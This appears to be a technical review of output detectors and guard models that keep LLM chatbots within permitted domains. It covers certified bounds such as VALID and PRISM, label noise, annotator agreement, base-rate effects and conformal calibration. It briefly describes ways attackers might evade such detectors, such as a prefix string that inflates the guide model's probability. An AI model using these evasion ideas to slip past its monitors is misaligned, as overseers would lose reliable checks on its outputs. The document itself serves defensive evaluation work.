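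*BEAVER* (2025) computes lower and upper limits on the total probability that a model's response satisfies a rule, but only for a given request. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an exact calculation is impossible in general, because the number of possible outputs is the vocabulary size raised to the power of the output's length. The limits can be very far apart. *Lumos* (2025) tested ten requests, each with 50 randomly chosen attempts to get round the model's safety training. For Llama 3.2 3B, the median lower limit on the probability of a safe response was 57% and the median upper limit was 100%.

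A deployer could instead certify the detector's error rate. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) does this for language models that judge outputs, but only if the certification sample and future traffic come from the same distribution. Even if the sample includes attacks, the guarantee no longer holds if users invent different ones.

### VALID on medical questions

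In their main experiment, Emde and colleagues used Llama 3 8B as L and medical research questions from PubMedQA as the permitted domain. They trained a 184-million-parameter guide model from scratch on about 200,000 PubMedQA question-and-answer pairs, then on answers that L generated. The out-of-domain answers came from SQuAD, a general reading-comprehension dataset, with its medical topics removed.

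The figures given earlier, 99% of out-of-domain answers caught and 1% of medical ones wrongly rejected, come from this experiment's dataset answers. The researchers made the test easier by removing SQuAD answers that were not clearly out-of-domain, such as "10 million people every year", which could be about a disease or a city's visitors. They also focused on answers of at least ten tokens, but a deployed system has to judge short and ambiguous answers too.

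They then had L answer the questions itself, which is closer to real use. They describe the separation as strong, but their published figures imply much higher error rates. For each out-of-domain answer, they divide the probability that L gave it by VALID's bound. With a single attempt, VALID rejects an answer exactly when this ratio is above 1, so the percentiles show roughly how many answers got through:

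| Medical answers wrongly rejected | Ratio, 10th percentile | Ratio, median | Out-of-domain answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10⁻¹⁹⁸ | 10⁻¹⁰ | More than 50% |
| 5% | 10⁻⁴² | 10¹⁸ | 10–50% |
| 10% | 10⁻⁸ | 10³³ | 10–50% |
| 20% | 10³ | 10⁵⁰ | Less than 10% |

At a false positive rate of 1%, VALID caught 99% of the dataset answers but fewer than half of the generated ones. The threshold in the first row depends on only a handful of unusual medical answers, so that row is the least certain. The paper's best threshold for generated answers is a median ratio of 10⁴⁰. According to the table, that threshold wrongly rejects between 10% and 20% of medical answers.

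The researchers also measured how much accuracy fell when they required a certificate. They set k so that every out-of-domain answer in their collection had a bound of at most ε. A question then counted as correct only if L chose the right option from yes, no and maybe, and VALID also accepted the dataset's written-out answer. L scored 73.4% without a certificate, 66.7% with ε at 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% with ε at 10⁻¹⁰. Among the questions L had got right, VALID therefore rejected about 9% of the written-out answers with ε at 10⁻⁵ and about 35% with ε at 10⁻¹⁰.

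The score fell much more on medical questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions. It was only 37.1% with ε at 1, which is no restriction because no probability can exceed 1, and 14.1% with ε at 10⁻¹⁰. With a looser threshold, the system scored 65%. Emde and colleagues found that a guide model trained on PubMedQA classed many MMLU answers as out-of-domain. The guide model had evidently learned the style of medical research papers as well as their subject. Emde and colleagues expect training on questions like those in MMLU to help.

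### Starting from a pretrained guide model

In *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) attribute VALID's weaknesses to training the guide model from scratch. An organisation may have only a few thousand suitable texts, too few for a model to learn much about language. Their method, PRISM, starts from Llama 3.2 1B, which has already been pretrained on a broad range of text.

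That knowledge is also a problem, because the model can predict tax advice as easily as health advice. When used as a guide model without further training, it had an AUROC of 0.29, which is worse than chance. The researchers therefore fine-tuned it on 20,000 medical answers and about 20,000 out-of-domain answers. The out-of-domain answers came from SQuAD, ShareGPT (users' conversations with ChatGPT) and a collection generated by a larger Llama model. VALID needs no out-of-domain examples for training.

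They tried four training losses. In the table, y₊ is an in-domain answer, y₋ is an out-of-domain answer, G₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before fine-tuning, β is a constant, and σ converts a number to a value between 0 and 1. Each loss is averaged over the training examples.

| Version | Loss to minimise |
|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | −log G(y₊) + log G(y₋) |
| Negative preference optimisation | −log G(y₊) + (2/β) log(1 + (G(y₋)/G₀(y₋))^β) |
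| Direct preference optimisation | −log σ( β log(G(y₊)/G₀(y₊)) − β log(G(y₋)/G₀(y₋)) ) |
| Binary classification | −log σ(s(y₊)) − log(1 − σ(s(y₋))) |

Gradient ascent makes medical answers more probable and out-of-domain answers less probable, with no limit on how far the probability of out-of-domain answers can fall. Negative preference optimisation has the same aim, but it lowers an out-of-domain answer's probability less strongly once that answer is much less probable than it was under the original model. Direct preference optimisation trains on pairs of medical and out-of-domain answers and widens the gap in probability between them. The classification version produces a single score s(y) for the whole answer instead of predicting tokens.

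The researchers tested each guide model on 1,000 answers from the same sources as the training data, then on L's own answers to the same questions:

| Guide model | Dataset answers: medical rejected | Dataset answers: outside missed | Generated answers: medical rejected | Generated answers: outside missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VALID, 200,000 examples | 2.7% | 7.6% | 9.4% | 9.5% |
| VALID, 20,000 examples | 4.1% | 3.6% | 8.7% | 8.6% |
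| Gradient ascent | 1.6% | 3.2% | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| Negative preference | 1.2% | 2.0% | 3.3% | 7.7% |
| Direct preference | 1.6% | 2.5% | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| Classification | 0.1% | 0% | 8.6% | 1.5% |

VALID's results on generated answers agree well with those implied by Emde and colleagues' percentiles. Gradient ascent held up best. The classifier was almost perfect on dataset answers, but it wrongly rejected 8.6% of generated medical answers, compared with 0.1% of those from the dataset. This may be because it learned to recognise style. Its medical examples came from research papers, while much of its out-of-domain text came from chatbots, so a medical answer written by a chatbot could easily look out-of-domain.

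All of these rates may be somewhat optimistic. The paper describes choosing one threshold on separate validation data, but its appendix lists a threshold of 4.8 for VALID on dataset answers and 3.7 on generated ones. If the researchers picked the best threshold for each test, a deployer who must choose one in advance would get worse results.

They also tested the guide models on 1,000 non-medical conversations from each of two collections absent from training, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. VALID had an F1 of 0.92 on LMSYS-Chat-1M and 0.97 on WildChat, gradient ascent had 0.98 and 0.99, and the classifier had 0.99 on both. The classifier evidently works on new subjects and new chatbots. But the paper doesn't specify whether the medical answers in this test again came from PubMedQA. If they did, the medical and non-medical responses differed in style as well as subject, and this was a far out-of-domain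 test.

### Why VALID scored 66.7% in one paper and 31.8% in another

Zhang, Qian and colleagues repeated the certified test on PubMedQA, and their results for VALID were far below the original ones:

| Guide model | No certificate | ε = 10⁻⁵ | ε = 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| VALID, original paper | 73.4% | 66.7% | 47.7% |
| VALID, rerun | 72.5% | 31.8% | 0.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 72.5% | 65.5% | 45.1% |
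| Negative preference | 72.5% | 32.3% | 14.3% |
| Direct preference | 72.5% | 28.5% | 13.2% |
| Classification | 72.5% | 72.4% | 72.4% |

The paper doesn't discuss the gap. The most likely cause is the collection of out-of-domain answers used to set the threshold. Because ε is the highest bound in the collection, a single answer can determine k. Suppose an out-of-domain answer has 20 tokens and G gives each a probability of 0.01. Its bound stays below 10⁻⁵ as long as k is at most 5.8. If the collection also contains a 20-token answer that is really medical, and G gives each of its tokens a probability of 0.2, k has to fall to about 1.5, and VALID will reject many more proper medical answers.

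Emde and colleagues used only SQuAD and removed ambiguous answers by hand or by topic. PRISM's collection added two sets of chatbot conversations, and the paper acknowledges that some medical ones may have passed its filter. Another of its tests supports this explanation. When the out-of-domain texts were LMSYS conversations, VALID had to reject more than half of the medical answers to reach any ε below 1. In the rerun, it rejected about the same share, 56%, of the answers to questions that L got right.

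The choice of guide model may have contributed. Emde and colleagues published two for medical questions, one trained on the dataset's answers and one trained further on Llama's answers, and the PRISM paper doesn't say which it used. Whichever it was, adding texts to the collection can raise the highest bound but never lower it, so a deployer who tests the same system more thoroughly may get a worse certificate. Values of ε are comparable only if they come from the same collection.

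### When the guide model is a classifier

PRISM's classifier kept its accuracy of 72.4% as ε fell from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰, which is nominally a stricter guarantee. Accuracy did not drop because the size of ε means very little when G is a classifier score.

The proof of the bound doesn't require G to be a probability distribution, only a ceiling B(y) for each response that doesn't depend on the request. If the system accepts y only when L(y|x) ≤ B(y), then M(y|x) ≤ T × B(y) for any B. A deployer could take any classifier and set B(y) to 1 for the responses it passes and 10⁻¹⁰⁰ for those it flags. If the classifier flags every out-of-domain answer in the test collection, the system has a certificate of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Changing that number to 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ would lower the certified bound without changing how the classifier labels any response. The certificate establishes only that the classifier missed no out-of-domain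 answers in the collection.

The paper's figures suggest that this is happening. On a logarithmic scale, the typical ratio between L's probability and the bound was 155 for VALID and 3,217 for the classifier. When the researchers built the classifier from a different model, Qwen3 0.6B, the figure rose to 54,580, but the error rates hardly changed.

A probability distribution is more constrained than a classifier's scores because its values over all possible responses add up to 1, so raising the probability of some texts lowers that of others. This is why a fixed threshold can limit the total probability of all forbidden responses, as in the work of Vyas and colleagues. A classifier's scores over the forbidden responses can add up to anything, so a fixed threshold on them gives no such limit. The classifier may still be the better detector, but the evidence for that is its measured error rates.

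### Responses that the guide model cannot judge

The guide model, G, doesn't see the request, which protects it from attackers but also causes mistakes. In the earlier tax chatbot example, G gives "Once a year" the same probability whether the user asked about tax reports or showers. VALID could still reject the answer for one question and not the other, because L's probability depends on the request. But if L gives the answer a similarly high probability in both cases, VALID will accept both or reject both.

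Emde and colleagues suggest training L to repeat the subject of the question, so that it would answer "You should shower once a year". The word "shower" would then lower the probability G assigns to the answer. This makes answers wordier, and it depends on L repeating the subject even under attack. PRISM has the same weakness, and its developers leave to future work a guide model that takes the request into account.

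An attacker might also ask L to begin its answer with a string such as "!!!-+!" that happens to raise G's probability. The theorem still holds, but the bound is higher than an estimate from the test collection, because no answer in the collection starts that way. Finding such a string would be hard, because the attacker sees only whether the system answers, not G's probabilities.

A response can also be on topic but false. Emde and colleagues expect VALID to have trouble distinguishing a sentence from a similar one with the opposite meaning. To test this, PRISM's developers reversed the correct answers in PubMedQA and had Llama 3 8B write convincing explanations for the false answers. These responses would be in-domain but off-policy for a health chatbot.

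| Guide model | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| VALID, 20,000 examples | 0.737 | 0.585 |
| VALID, 200,000 examples | 0.801 | 0.637 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.835 | 0.719 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, not fine-tuned | 0.841 | 0.724 |
| Negative preference | 0.852 | 0.703 |
| Direct preference | 0.860 | 0.717 |
| Classification | 0.924 | 0.799 |

Every guide model did worse here than on the out-of-domain tests, except the one without fine-tuning. That model had failed to separate medicine from other subjects, so its 0.841 is suspicious. A Llama model wrote the false explanations, whereas the true answers probably came from the dataset. L is also a Llama model and would tend to give Llama's prose a high probability, which raises the ratio and makes the text look suspect whether or not it is true. The classifier's training data included Llama's writing only as an example of out-of-domain text, so some of its 0.924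 may come from recognising Llama's writing. The paper reports no test on true explanations written by the same model, which would show how much this affects the score.

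## How much of the measured error comes from the labels and the test sets?

A measured error rate depends on the labels and the choice of test texts as well as on the detector. Disputable labels can raise the measured error of a good detector. If the unacceptable texts differ from the acceptable ones in style or length, even a bad detector can score well. No overall figure exists for how much of the published error comes from these faults, but in several tests they are large enough to change the conclusion.

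### News stories that fit two topics

Shaheen and Mendelson examined their detector's worst misses on AG News, where every story has one of four labels: World, Sports, Business or Sci/Tech. They fitted the detector to one permitted topic, then picked the stories from another topic that it scored as most typical of the permitted one.

When business was the domain, most of these misses were Sci/Tech stories about earnings and markets, such as one on Intel's higher profits. When Sci/Tech was the domain, many were business stories about software and telecoms, such as one on the phone company Cingular upgrading its data network. A reader could reasonably file either story under either topic, but the collection allows only one label per story.

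A fairly small share of mislabelled stories can greatly increase FPR@95. Suppose a detector separates two topics perfectly, but 10% of the stories labelled as outside the permitted topic really belong to it. To catch 95% of the "outside" stories, the detector has to flag half of the mislabelled ones. Because these score like permitted stories, the same threshold also flags half of the permitted stories. The detector would therefore have an FPR@95 of 50%, although its AUROC would still be 0.95.

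Shaheen and Mendelson conclude that many of the apparent errors come from overlap between topics. Their examples are convincing, but they chose the stories that looked most like the permitted topic and don't count how many of the misses are disputable overall. Their results by topic suggest that overlap is not the main cause. With the larger model, the FPR@95 was 31% for business and 45% for Sci/Tech, but 54% for sport and 59% for world news. Few sports stories could pass as another topic, so disputable labels are unlikely to explain why the detector did worse on sport than on business.

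Banking77 has a similar problem. *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (2020), which introduced the dataset, says that some of its 77 kinds of request partially overlap. For example, one kind covers cards that don't work and another covers activating a card. If a test permitted only requests about cards that don't work, the message "i cant seem to activate card" would count as out-of-domain, though it arguably describes such a card. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) reports that other researchers have also criticised the accuracy of some labels.

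### The same question in different words

In *SCOPE*, Li and colleagues had the open model Qwen2.5-14B write 500 paraphrases of Banking77 requests that kept the customer's intent. The table shows how many of these each detector flagged, and how many requests of truly unsupported kinds it flagged in the fine-grained test described earlier. The threshold was meant to flag about 5% of permitted requests:

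| Detector | Paraphrases flagged | Unsupported requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 100% | 18% |
| Principal component analysis | 89% | 12% |
| Nearest neighbours | 73% | 9% |
| Linear probe | 13% | 4% |

The first three detectors reacted far more to new wording than to a new kind of request. Whether that is a success depends on what the deployer wants to detect. For a bank that wants to answer its customers however they phrase their questions, every flagged paraphrase is a false alarm. The same flags are correct detections if a team wants to know when incoming text stops resembling its stored examples.

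The two columns are not strictly comparable because the researchers used different samples of outside text to help choose which of the model's layers to use. They used internet discussion posts for the paraphrase test and banking requests for the other test. A language model also wrote all the paraphrases, so the detectors may have responded to its style. Customers' own rewordings might set off fewer alarms.

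### Telling collections apart instead of subjects

Many tests take their in-domain and out-of-domain texts from unrelated collections. *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* (2022) describes one such benchmark, which includes film reviews, discussion posts and short questions, and says that researchers had not agreed on which benchmark to use. Such collections differ in punctuation, layout and length as well as subject, so a detector could do well by learning only that discussion posts contain email addresses.

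Emde and colleagues tried to remove such cues because models easily exploit formatting. They had a language model strip stray symbols and email addresses from the discussion posts while keeping the words in order. In Shakespeare's plays, they removed extra line breaks and changed the characters' names from capitals to ordinary type. They also added an old Bible to the outside texts because its language is close to Shakespeare's. They don't report error rates on the uncleaned texts, so the size of the cleaning's effect is unknown.

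The likelihood ratio's results show roughly how much easier mixed collections are. In Shaheen and Mendelson's tests, the ratio's FPR@95 was below 2% on unrelated collections but 67–80% when they split a single news collection by topic. Style can't account for the whole gap, because the unrelated collections also differ more in subject.

Testing on a held-out part of the same data doesn't reveal that a detector relies on a shortcut. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), a study of fake-news and sarcasm detectors, points out that a shortcut in the training portion is equally present in the test portion. It recommends testing on at least one other collection and checking whether accuracy holds up when length is controlled for.

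### When length distorts the result

Answer length was a problem in VALID's medical test. VALID puts an upper limit on an answer's probability, which should be low for out-of-domain answers and high for medical ones. But the limit depends on the guide model's probability for the whole answer, which shrinks with every token. The out-of-domain answers tended to be much shorter, which raised their limits relative to those of the medical answers.

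Suppose the guide model gives each token a probability of 0.2 in medical answers and 0.1 in outside answers. With one attempt and k = 1, VALID's formula gives these limits:

| | Medical answer | Outside answer |
|---|---|---|
| 30 tokens against 10 | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁷ |
| 20 tokens each | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹⁴ |

At unequal lengths the outside answer has the looser limit, although the guide model finds its words less likely.

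To correct for this, Emde and colleagues resampled both sets so that answer lengths had the same distribution between 15 and 38 tokens, a range that covered 67% of the medical answers and 58% of the others. The limits for the two groups then separated much more clearly, so the difference in length had made VALID look worse than it was. If the outside answers had been the longer ones, the difference would have made VALID look too good. The comparison covers only the limits, not false-alarm or miss rates, and it leaves out very short answers.

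### How often people agree on a violation

If two people disagree about whether a response breaks a rule, a detector will be wrong according to one of them whatever it does. Simple percentages can overstate agreement, because two people who both answer "no violation" nearly every time will usually match by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of matching labels and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each labeller uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

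*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) reports that people found violations in five of 30 sampled runs of AI agents. A committee of three language models found only one of these, but matched the people's labels on 24 of the 30 runs, or 80%. It must therefore have flagged two runs that people had not, making three in all. The agreement expected by chance is (5/30 × 3/30) + (25/30 × 27/30), or about 0.77, so kappa is only 0.14.

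*AdaGuard* uses another statistic, *Gwet's AC1*, because most of its labels are "compliant" and kappa can fall towards zero on such data even when raw agreement is high. With two labels, AC1 replaces kappa's pₑ with 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of texts that the two labellers flag. For the 30 agent runs, AC1 would be 0.74, which looks good even though the committee missed four out of five violations. If a benchmark publishes only one of these statistics, readers cannot tell how many violations the labellers missed.

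Agreement also varies with the rules. *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) checked whether a flight-booking assistant followed rules such as getting explicit confirmation before changing a booking. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people judged whether chatbot responses showed particular kinds of undesirable behaviour.

| Study | Labels compared | Matching | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues, 208 rule checks | Two people | – | 0.985 |
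| | People's consensus and a language model | 39.6% | 0.084 |
| *EUDAIMONIA*, 90 responses | Pairs of people | 88.9% | 0.76 |
| | One person and a language model | 86.7% | 0.71 |
| *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, 30 runs | Two people | 90% | 0.52 |
| | People and three language models | 80% | 0.14 |

The near-perfect agreement in the first row may not carry over to other people, because both labellers co-wrote the paper and knew the rules well. In *EUDAIMONIA*, two people gave different labels to about 11% of responses. A detector that agreed with the first person as often as the second person did would have a measured error rate of about 11%. On material like this, a gap of two or three percentage points between guard models may mean little.

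People agree less on difficult cases. For *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, language models generated both the texts and the labels, and the responses were deliberately close to the line between safe and unsafe. Ten people judged each sampled response against the relevant rule, and their individual answers matched the benchmark's labels only 72.6% of the time.

### Turning disagreement into a label

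Most benchmarks give each text a single label even when people disagree. *BabelSafe*'s check uses the majority view of the ten people and treats a five–five split as a tie. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) had three people review every case and required at least two to agree. A majority label doesn't show how many people disagreed. If six out of ten people think that "see a doctor if the pain lasts" breaks a ban on medical advice, the response gets the same label as one that all ten think breaks it.

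Other benchmarks collect no new judgements. *Safety-Flag* (2026) combines seven existing collections and keeps their original labels, including any mistakes. The policy benchmark by Kang and colleagues labels a text as a violation because a language model was told to write one. If the model wrote something harmless instead, a guard that correctly passes the text is marked wrong.

A language model that labels finished texts can be reliable for one set of rules and useless for another, as the table shows. In Mishra and colleagues' study, only 18% of the model's flags for revealing internal prices were correct, and none of its flags for missing confirmations were. The researchers had also used its labels as a reward to train another model to provoke violations. With one training method, the number of reported missing confirmations rose from 133 to 302, but a fixed rule in code confirmed none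 of them.

Replacing the faulty labels with fixed rules had little effect on the paper's main comparison. The best trained models provoked violations of 60% of the policies according to the original labels and 55% according to the fixed rules. The ranking of methods stayed the same, although bad labels can make the error rate for a single rule unreliable.

The choice of labelling model matters too. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three language models labelled the same medical answers with identical instructions, and the average kappa for their agreement was 0.118. Unclear instructions also cause disagreement. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), a person and an automated labeller sorted 105 responses by how the model had handled the request, and agreed on 72. Part of the disagreement came from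 how the instructions treated responses that mixed several behaviours.

### Why checking only the failures is misleading

Developers of guard models often re-examine their guard's apparent errors and find that the label was wrong. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that most of the guard's apparent misses were benchmark mistakes. *GLiGuard* (2026) finds that a notable portion of the guard's false positives rest on debatable labels, and infers that its true false positive rate is lower than the measured one. Both guards judge requests. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) finds a similar problem in image data, where images that every model gets wrong are disproportionately mislabelled or impossible to classify.

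But a review of failures alone can only lower the measured error rate. Suppose a test has 1,000 texts, 50 of them with wrong labels, and the guard disagrees with 100 labels. If 20 of those 100 labels are wrong, the review cuts the error rate from 10% to 8%. But the guard agreed with the other 30 wrong labels, so the test counted 30 real errors as correct. The true error rate is (80 + 30) / 1,000, or 11%, which is higher than the original 10%. *GLiGuard*'s inference would be safe only if its developers had also checked a sample of the texts that the guard seemed to get right.

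### What a better test set would contain

A health service could avoid most of these faults by varying subject and style separately:

| | Familiar style | Unfamiliar style |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted subject | Health advice in the service's usual wording | The same advice in dialect or as a long letter |
| Outside subject | Tax advice in the service's usual wording | Tax advice written like a forum post |

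If a test set combines unrelated collections, for example health advice in the usual wording and tax advice in dialect, it can't show whether the detector responds to topic or style. Adding health advice in dialect and tax advice in the usual wording separates the two, because a detector that responds to style will flag the former and pass the latter. All four groups should have the same range of lengths. If scoring every text by its length alone gives an AUROC far from 0.5, length could explain part of the result.

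A test of written rules needs pairs of responses that share a topic and vocabulary but in which only one response breaks the rule. *HaloGuard 1.0* builds its training data from requests paired in this way. To test a ban on diagnosis, the service could pair "Your rash is shingles" with "Only a doctor can tell you whether your rash is shingles".

Before labeling starts, the service should decide the borderline cases, such as whether a question about health insurance is in-domain. At least three people who did not write the rules should then judge each response independently, with the request and the policy available to them. Publishing their individual votes would let others calculate separate error rates for unanimous and disputed responses. If the error rate is high on unanimous responses, the errors clearly come from the detector. If many responses are disputed under one rule, the service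 should probably rewrite that rule.

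## How many alarms are false once a detector meets real traffic?

When violations are rare, most alarms are false, even if the detector makes few errors on a test set. In many test sets, about half the text is unacceptable, while a deployed chatbot may break its rules in only one response out of a hundred or a thousand. The lowest published refusal rates from live systems are below 0.1% of traffic, but these rates don't measure how many refusals were correct or how many violations got through.

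### The effect of the base rate

Suppose a chatbot gives 100,000 responses a day, and the deployer uses the guard that caught 93.2% of harmful responses at a 5% false positive rate in Reflection's test. The number of correct alarms depends on the *base rate*, the share of responses that are in fact off-policy:

| Base rate | Off-policy responses caught | Off-policy responses missed | Acceptable responses flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
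|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,320 | 680 | 4,500 | 67% |
| 1% | 932 | 68 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 93 | 7 | 4,995 | 2% |

The last column is the precision. For a base rate π, recall R and false positive rate F, it is

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Half of the alarms are right when the two terms in the denominator are equal, which gives

F = πR / (1 − π)

With a base rate of 1%, the required false positive rate F is 0.01 × 0.932 / 0.99, or about 0.94%. With a base rate of 0.1%, F is about 0.09%. Both figures assume that recall stays at 93.2%. If a higher threshold lowered recall to 70%, F would have to be 0.71% at the 1% base rate.

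On IBM's production texts, about 95% of the alarms from the health-advice detector trained in two stages were false (all but 8 of about 153). Only 0.16% of the texts contained health advice.

The 5% false positive rate in the table is uncertain. Ovalle and colleagues warn that the rate on production data may differ from the rate in their test, and they advise teams to choose a threshold using a labelled sample of their own conversations. They also chose the threshold that gave 5% on the test texts themselves, so even new texts of the same kind could give a somewhat different rate.

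### Choosing a threshold from the costs

A deployer that can put a price on each kind of error can choose the threshold with the lowest total cost. Suppose a stricter threshold lowers the guard's false positive rate from 5% to 1% and its recall from 93.2% to 75%. At a base rate of 1%, it avoids 3,960 false alarms a day but misses 182 more violations. The stricter threshold is therefore cheaper unless a miss costs more than about 22 times as much as a false alarm, or more than about 220 times as much at a base rate of 0.1%.

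For a single response with probability p of being off-policy, the rule is to flag it if

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 22 times as bad as a false alarm, the deployer should flag any response whose probability of being a violation is above 1/23, or about 4%. That probability has to be the one for real traffic. A guard trained on data in which half the texts are violations may give a response a score of 0.95, which means odds of 19 to 1. In traffic where 1% of responses are violations, the odds for the same response are only 19 to 99, or a probability of 16%.

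The harm a false alarm does depends on what happens to the flagged query. Having a staff member read a log does less harm than refusing to answer a patient. When Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, it sent flagged queries to a less capable model instead of refusing them. Users whose harmless questions were flagged still got an answer, which made a cautious threshold easier to justify.

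Many developers set a limit on false alarms instead of estimating costs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's classifiers for detecting requests and responses about weapons of mass destruction. The researchers tried many pairs of thresholds, one for requests and one for responses, and kept the pair that caught the most attacks within three limits. One limit was a rise of at most 0.5 percentage points in the false positive rate on longer WildChat conversations.

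### Adding a second check

One option is to run a second detector on only the texts that the first one flags. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first detector's, it would wrongly confirm 5% of the 4,950 false alarms, or about 248. It would also confirm 93.2% of the 932 correct alarms, or 869, which would raise the share of alarms that are correct from 16% to 78%.

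The gain is much smaller if both detectors make mistakes on the same texts. A health chatbot's answer about overdose symptoms might trigger a false alarm from any detector that associates overdoses with self-harm. If the second detector confirmed 60% of the false alarms, 2,970 would remain. Even if it confirmed every correct alarm, only 24% of the remaining alarms would be correct.

*SIRF* (2026) describes a live system for moderating online content in which a second model reviews cases flagged by a simpler one. The second model releases a case only if it is extremely confident that the case is harmless, and it removed about a fifth of the first model's false alarms. In the example above, that would raise the share of correct alarms from 16% to only 19%. The system's developers chose very cautious thresholds, so a second check could remove more false alarms than this.

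Anthropic's later system combines a linear probe with a separate classifier. The probe reads every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to the classifier. For those exchanges, the system averages the two detectors' scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe. It then flags 0.05% of all traffic, or 50 in every 100,000 exchanges. *Constitutional Classifiers++* found little overlap between the two detectors' errors, but measured it only on attempted attacks. The result is evidence that the detectors miss different attacks, but it doesn't show whether they raise false alarms on different harmless texts.

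### Calibrating the false positive rate

*Conformal calibration* sets a threshold that comes with a limit on the false positive rate. It works with any score, including those from probes and guard models, and needs only acceptable examples that the deployer did not use to build the detector. The deployer scores M such examples and chooses a target rate ε, such as 5%. The threshold is the score that a share 1 − ε of the examples do not exceed. If future in-domain texts come from the same source as the examples, then

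probability of a false alarm ≤ ε + 1/(M + 1)

For example, with 200 examples and a target of 5%, the threshold is the 190th lowest score. A new in-domain text is equally likely to take any of 201 places in the ranking. Eleven of these are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 11/201, or 5.47%, just below the limit of 5.50%.

That limit is an average over all the sets of examples the deployer might have drawn. With 200 examples, the rate for a particular set typically differs from the average by about 1.6 percentage points. When Li and colleagues tested their SCOPE system using a linear probe and a 5% target, the measured rate ranged from 1.1% on travel requests to 8.6% on banking requests.

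A very low limit on the false positive rate also needs many examples. With 200 examples, the limit cannot be lower than 1/201, or about 0.5%, whatever the target. At a base rate of 0.1%, the false positive rate has to be about 0.09% for half of the alarms to be right, and guaranteeing that rate takes more than 1,000 examples.

Conformal calibration does not limit how many unacceptable texts the detector misses. A detector that gave every text a random score would satisfy the guarantee, flag about 5% of all texts and miss about 95% of the unacceptable ones.

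### A good ranking that catches nothing

Li and colleagues' transfer test shows that this problem is not limited to useless scores. The permitted texts were internet discussion posts. The researchers used short questions from a collection called TREC as outside examples to choose which of the model's layers to use and to train the probe. They then tested the detectors on a stream of sentence pairs from another collection, MNLI, with a target false positive rate of 5%:

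| Detector | AUROC | Outside texts caught | Streams identified as outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.84 | 0% | 0% |
| Principal component analysis | 0.81 | 0% | 0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.80 | 0% | 0% |
| Linear probe | 0.75 | 40% | 85% |

A detector can have an AUROC of 0.84 and still catch no outside texts. If every outside text scored higher than exactly 84% of the permitted texts, the AUROC would be 0.84, but none would reach the threshold, which is higher than the scores of 95% of the permitted texts. The probe had the lowest AUROC of the four detectors but was the only one to catch any outside texts. The share it caught varied widely across five runs, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points.

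The last column comes from a *sequential test*, which asks whether a whole stream of texts triggers more alarms than permitted traffic should. It starts with a value of 1 and multiplies it after each text by

p₁ / ε if the detector flags the text, or (1 − p₁) / (1 − ε) if it does not

Here p₁ is the share of alarms the researchers expect in an outside stream, and ε includes the small 1/(M + 1) correction. They set p₁ to 30% and ε to 5%, so each alarm multiplies the value by about 6 and each text without an alarm multiplies it by about 0.74. The test classifies the stream as outside if the value reaches 100. If permitted traffic triggers alarms at no more than the calibrated rate, the chance that the test ever misclassifies it as outside is at most 1%, however long the test runs and however often staff check it.

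The value tends to grow only if the detector flags more than about 15% of the stream. A detector can therefore miss most outside texts and still identify a stream made up only of them, as the probe did. In the fine-grained Banking77 test, Mahalanobis distance caught only 18% of outside requests but identified 76% of such streams.

In real traffic, outside texts arrive mixed with permitted ones. If a detector caught 93.2% of outside texts and flagged 5% of permitted ones, the test's value would tend to grow only once outside texts made up about 11% of the stream. The test could therefore detect that a chatbot has started to receive a different kind of traffic, but it would probably miss a steady 1% of off-topic requests.

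### Conformal calibration with disabled neurons

Gupta, Kaur and colleagues (2025), in *Polysemantic Dropout*, applied conformal calibration to a different score. They expected a specialised model's answers to withstand the loss of neurons better on in-domain questions than on others. They measured this by disabling the most active neurons in one layer, five at a time and up to 30, until another language model judged that the answer's meaning had changed. They treated a question as more likely to be out of domain if disabling fewer neurons changed the answer.

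They compared each question's score with those of in-domain examples to get a *p-value*:

p = (number of examples with an equal or higher score + 1) / (number of examples + 1)

A low p-value means that few in-domain questions look as suspect as the one being tested. The researchers calculated a p-value for each of three layers, doubled the average, and flagged the question if the result was below ε. Doubling preserves the limit on false alarms even if the three layers tend to make the same mistakes.

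The method uses the model's answers to judge requests. For a model specialised in eye care, the AUROC was 0.83 when the outside questions were about Covid-19 and 0.91 when they came from medical entrance exams. For a mental-health model, the AUROCs were 0.95 and 0.96. The eye-care model's false positive rate stayed within the limit at every ε tested, from 0 to 50%. The mental-health model's rate exceeded the limit at the higher values of ε, which the researchers attribute to calibration data that did not represent the domain well enough.

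The reported gain from p-values is hard to explain, because converting a score to a p-value preserves the order of the questions and so should hardly change the AUROC. Yet with a single layer of the eye-care model, the AUROC on the Covid-19 questions was 0.53 for the raw score and 0.77 for the p-value. The two methods may have differed in how they treated questions whose answers did not change when 30 neurons were disabled.

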